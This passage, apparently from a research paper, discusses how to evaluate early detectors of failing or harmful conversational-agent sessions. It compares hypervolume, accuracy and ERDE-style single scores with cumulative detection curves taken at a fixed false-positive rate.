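Ranking detectors by hypervolume can reverse their order by accuracy. On the appointment-booking dialogues, a detector that relied only on accumulated evidence from individual turns reached an accuracy of 0.811, but its hypervolume was 0.118 because it raised its alarms so late. Combining that evidence with an ordinary prediction from the conversation so far lowered the best accuracy to 0.797 but raised the hypervolume to 0.511. In a simulated household where agents carry out tasks by text, asking a large language model for the probability of failure after every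 turn gave the highest accuracy, 0.966. The study's own system had a lower accuracy, 0.943, but a larger hypervolume, 0.896 against 0.846.

Hypervolume, like AUROC, reduces a whole curve to one number, including parts that no operator would use, such as very early alarms that are wrong half the time. Accuracy is also a poor vertical axis when harm is rare. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. For harmful sessions, a cumulative detection curve at a fixed session false-positive rate is more useful.

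### When a single number is useful

A single number is useful mostly for practical reasons. Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019), in *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection*, credit ERDE with turning the depression data into a benchmark for comparing studies, and the first competition attracted 30 entries. Training also needs a single objective, and *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) builds a version of ERDE into the training loss. But a detector trained this way also picks up the measure's faults. For instance, its training doesn't reward catching a harmful session long after the deadline.

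A single number is the right basis for a decision when its penalties reflect the operator's own priorities. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as 50 interrupted users can set c_fp to 0.02, weight the sessions to match real traffic and choose the threshold with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for delay should then depend on how quickly the harm happens, and may have a very different shape from ERDE's curve. Few researchers know what these penalties should be, and different operators would set them differently.

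For published comparisons, a curve is therefore better than a single score. If one detector's curve is higher at every turn, at the same session false-positive rate, that detector is better however heavily the operator penalizes delay. If the curves cross, one detector catches more sessions early and the other catches more in the end. A single score would still rank one above the other, but the ranking would depend on a deadline or a value of p that someone else had chosen.
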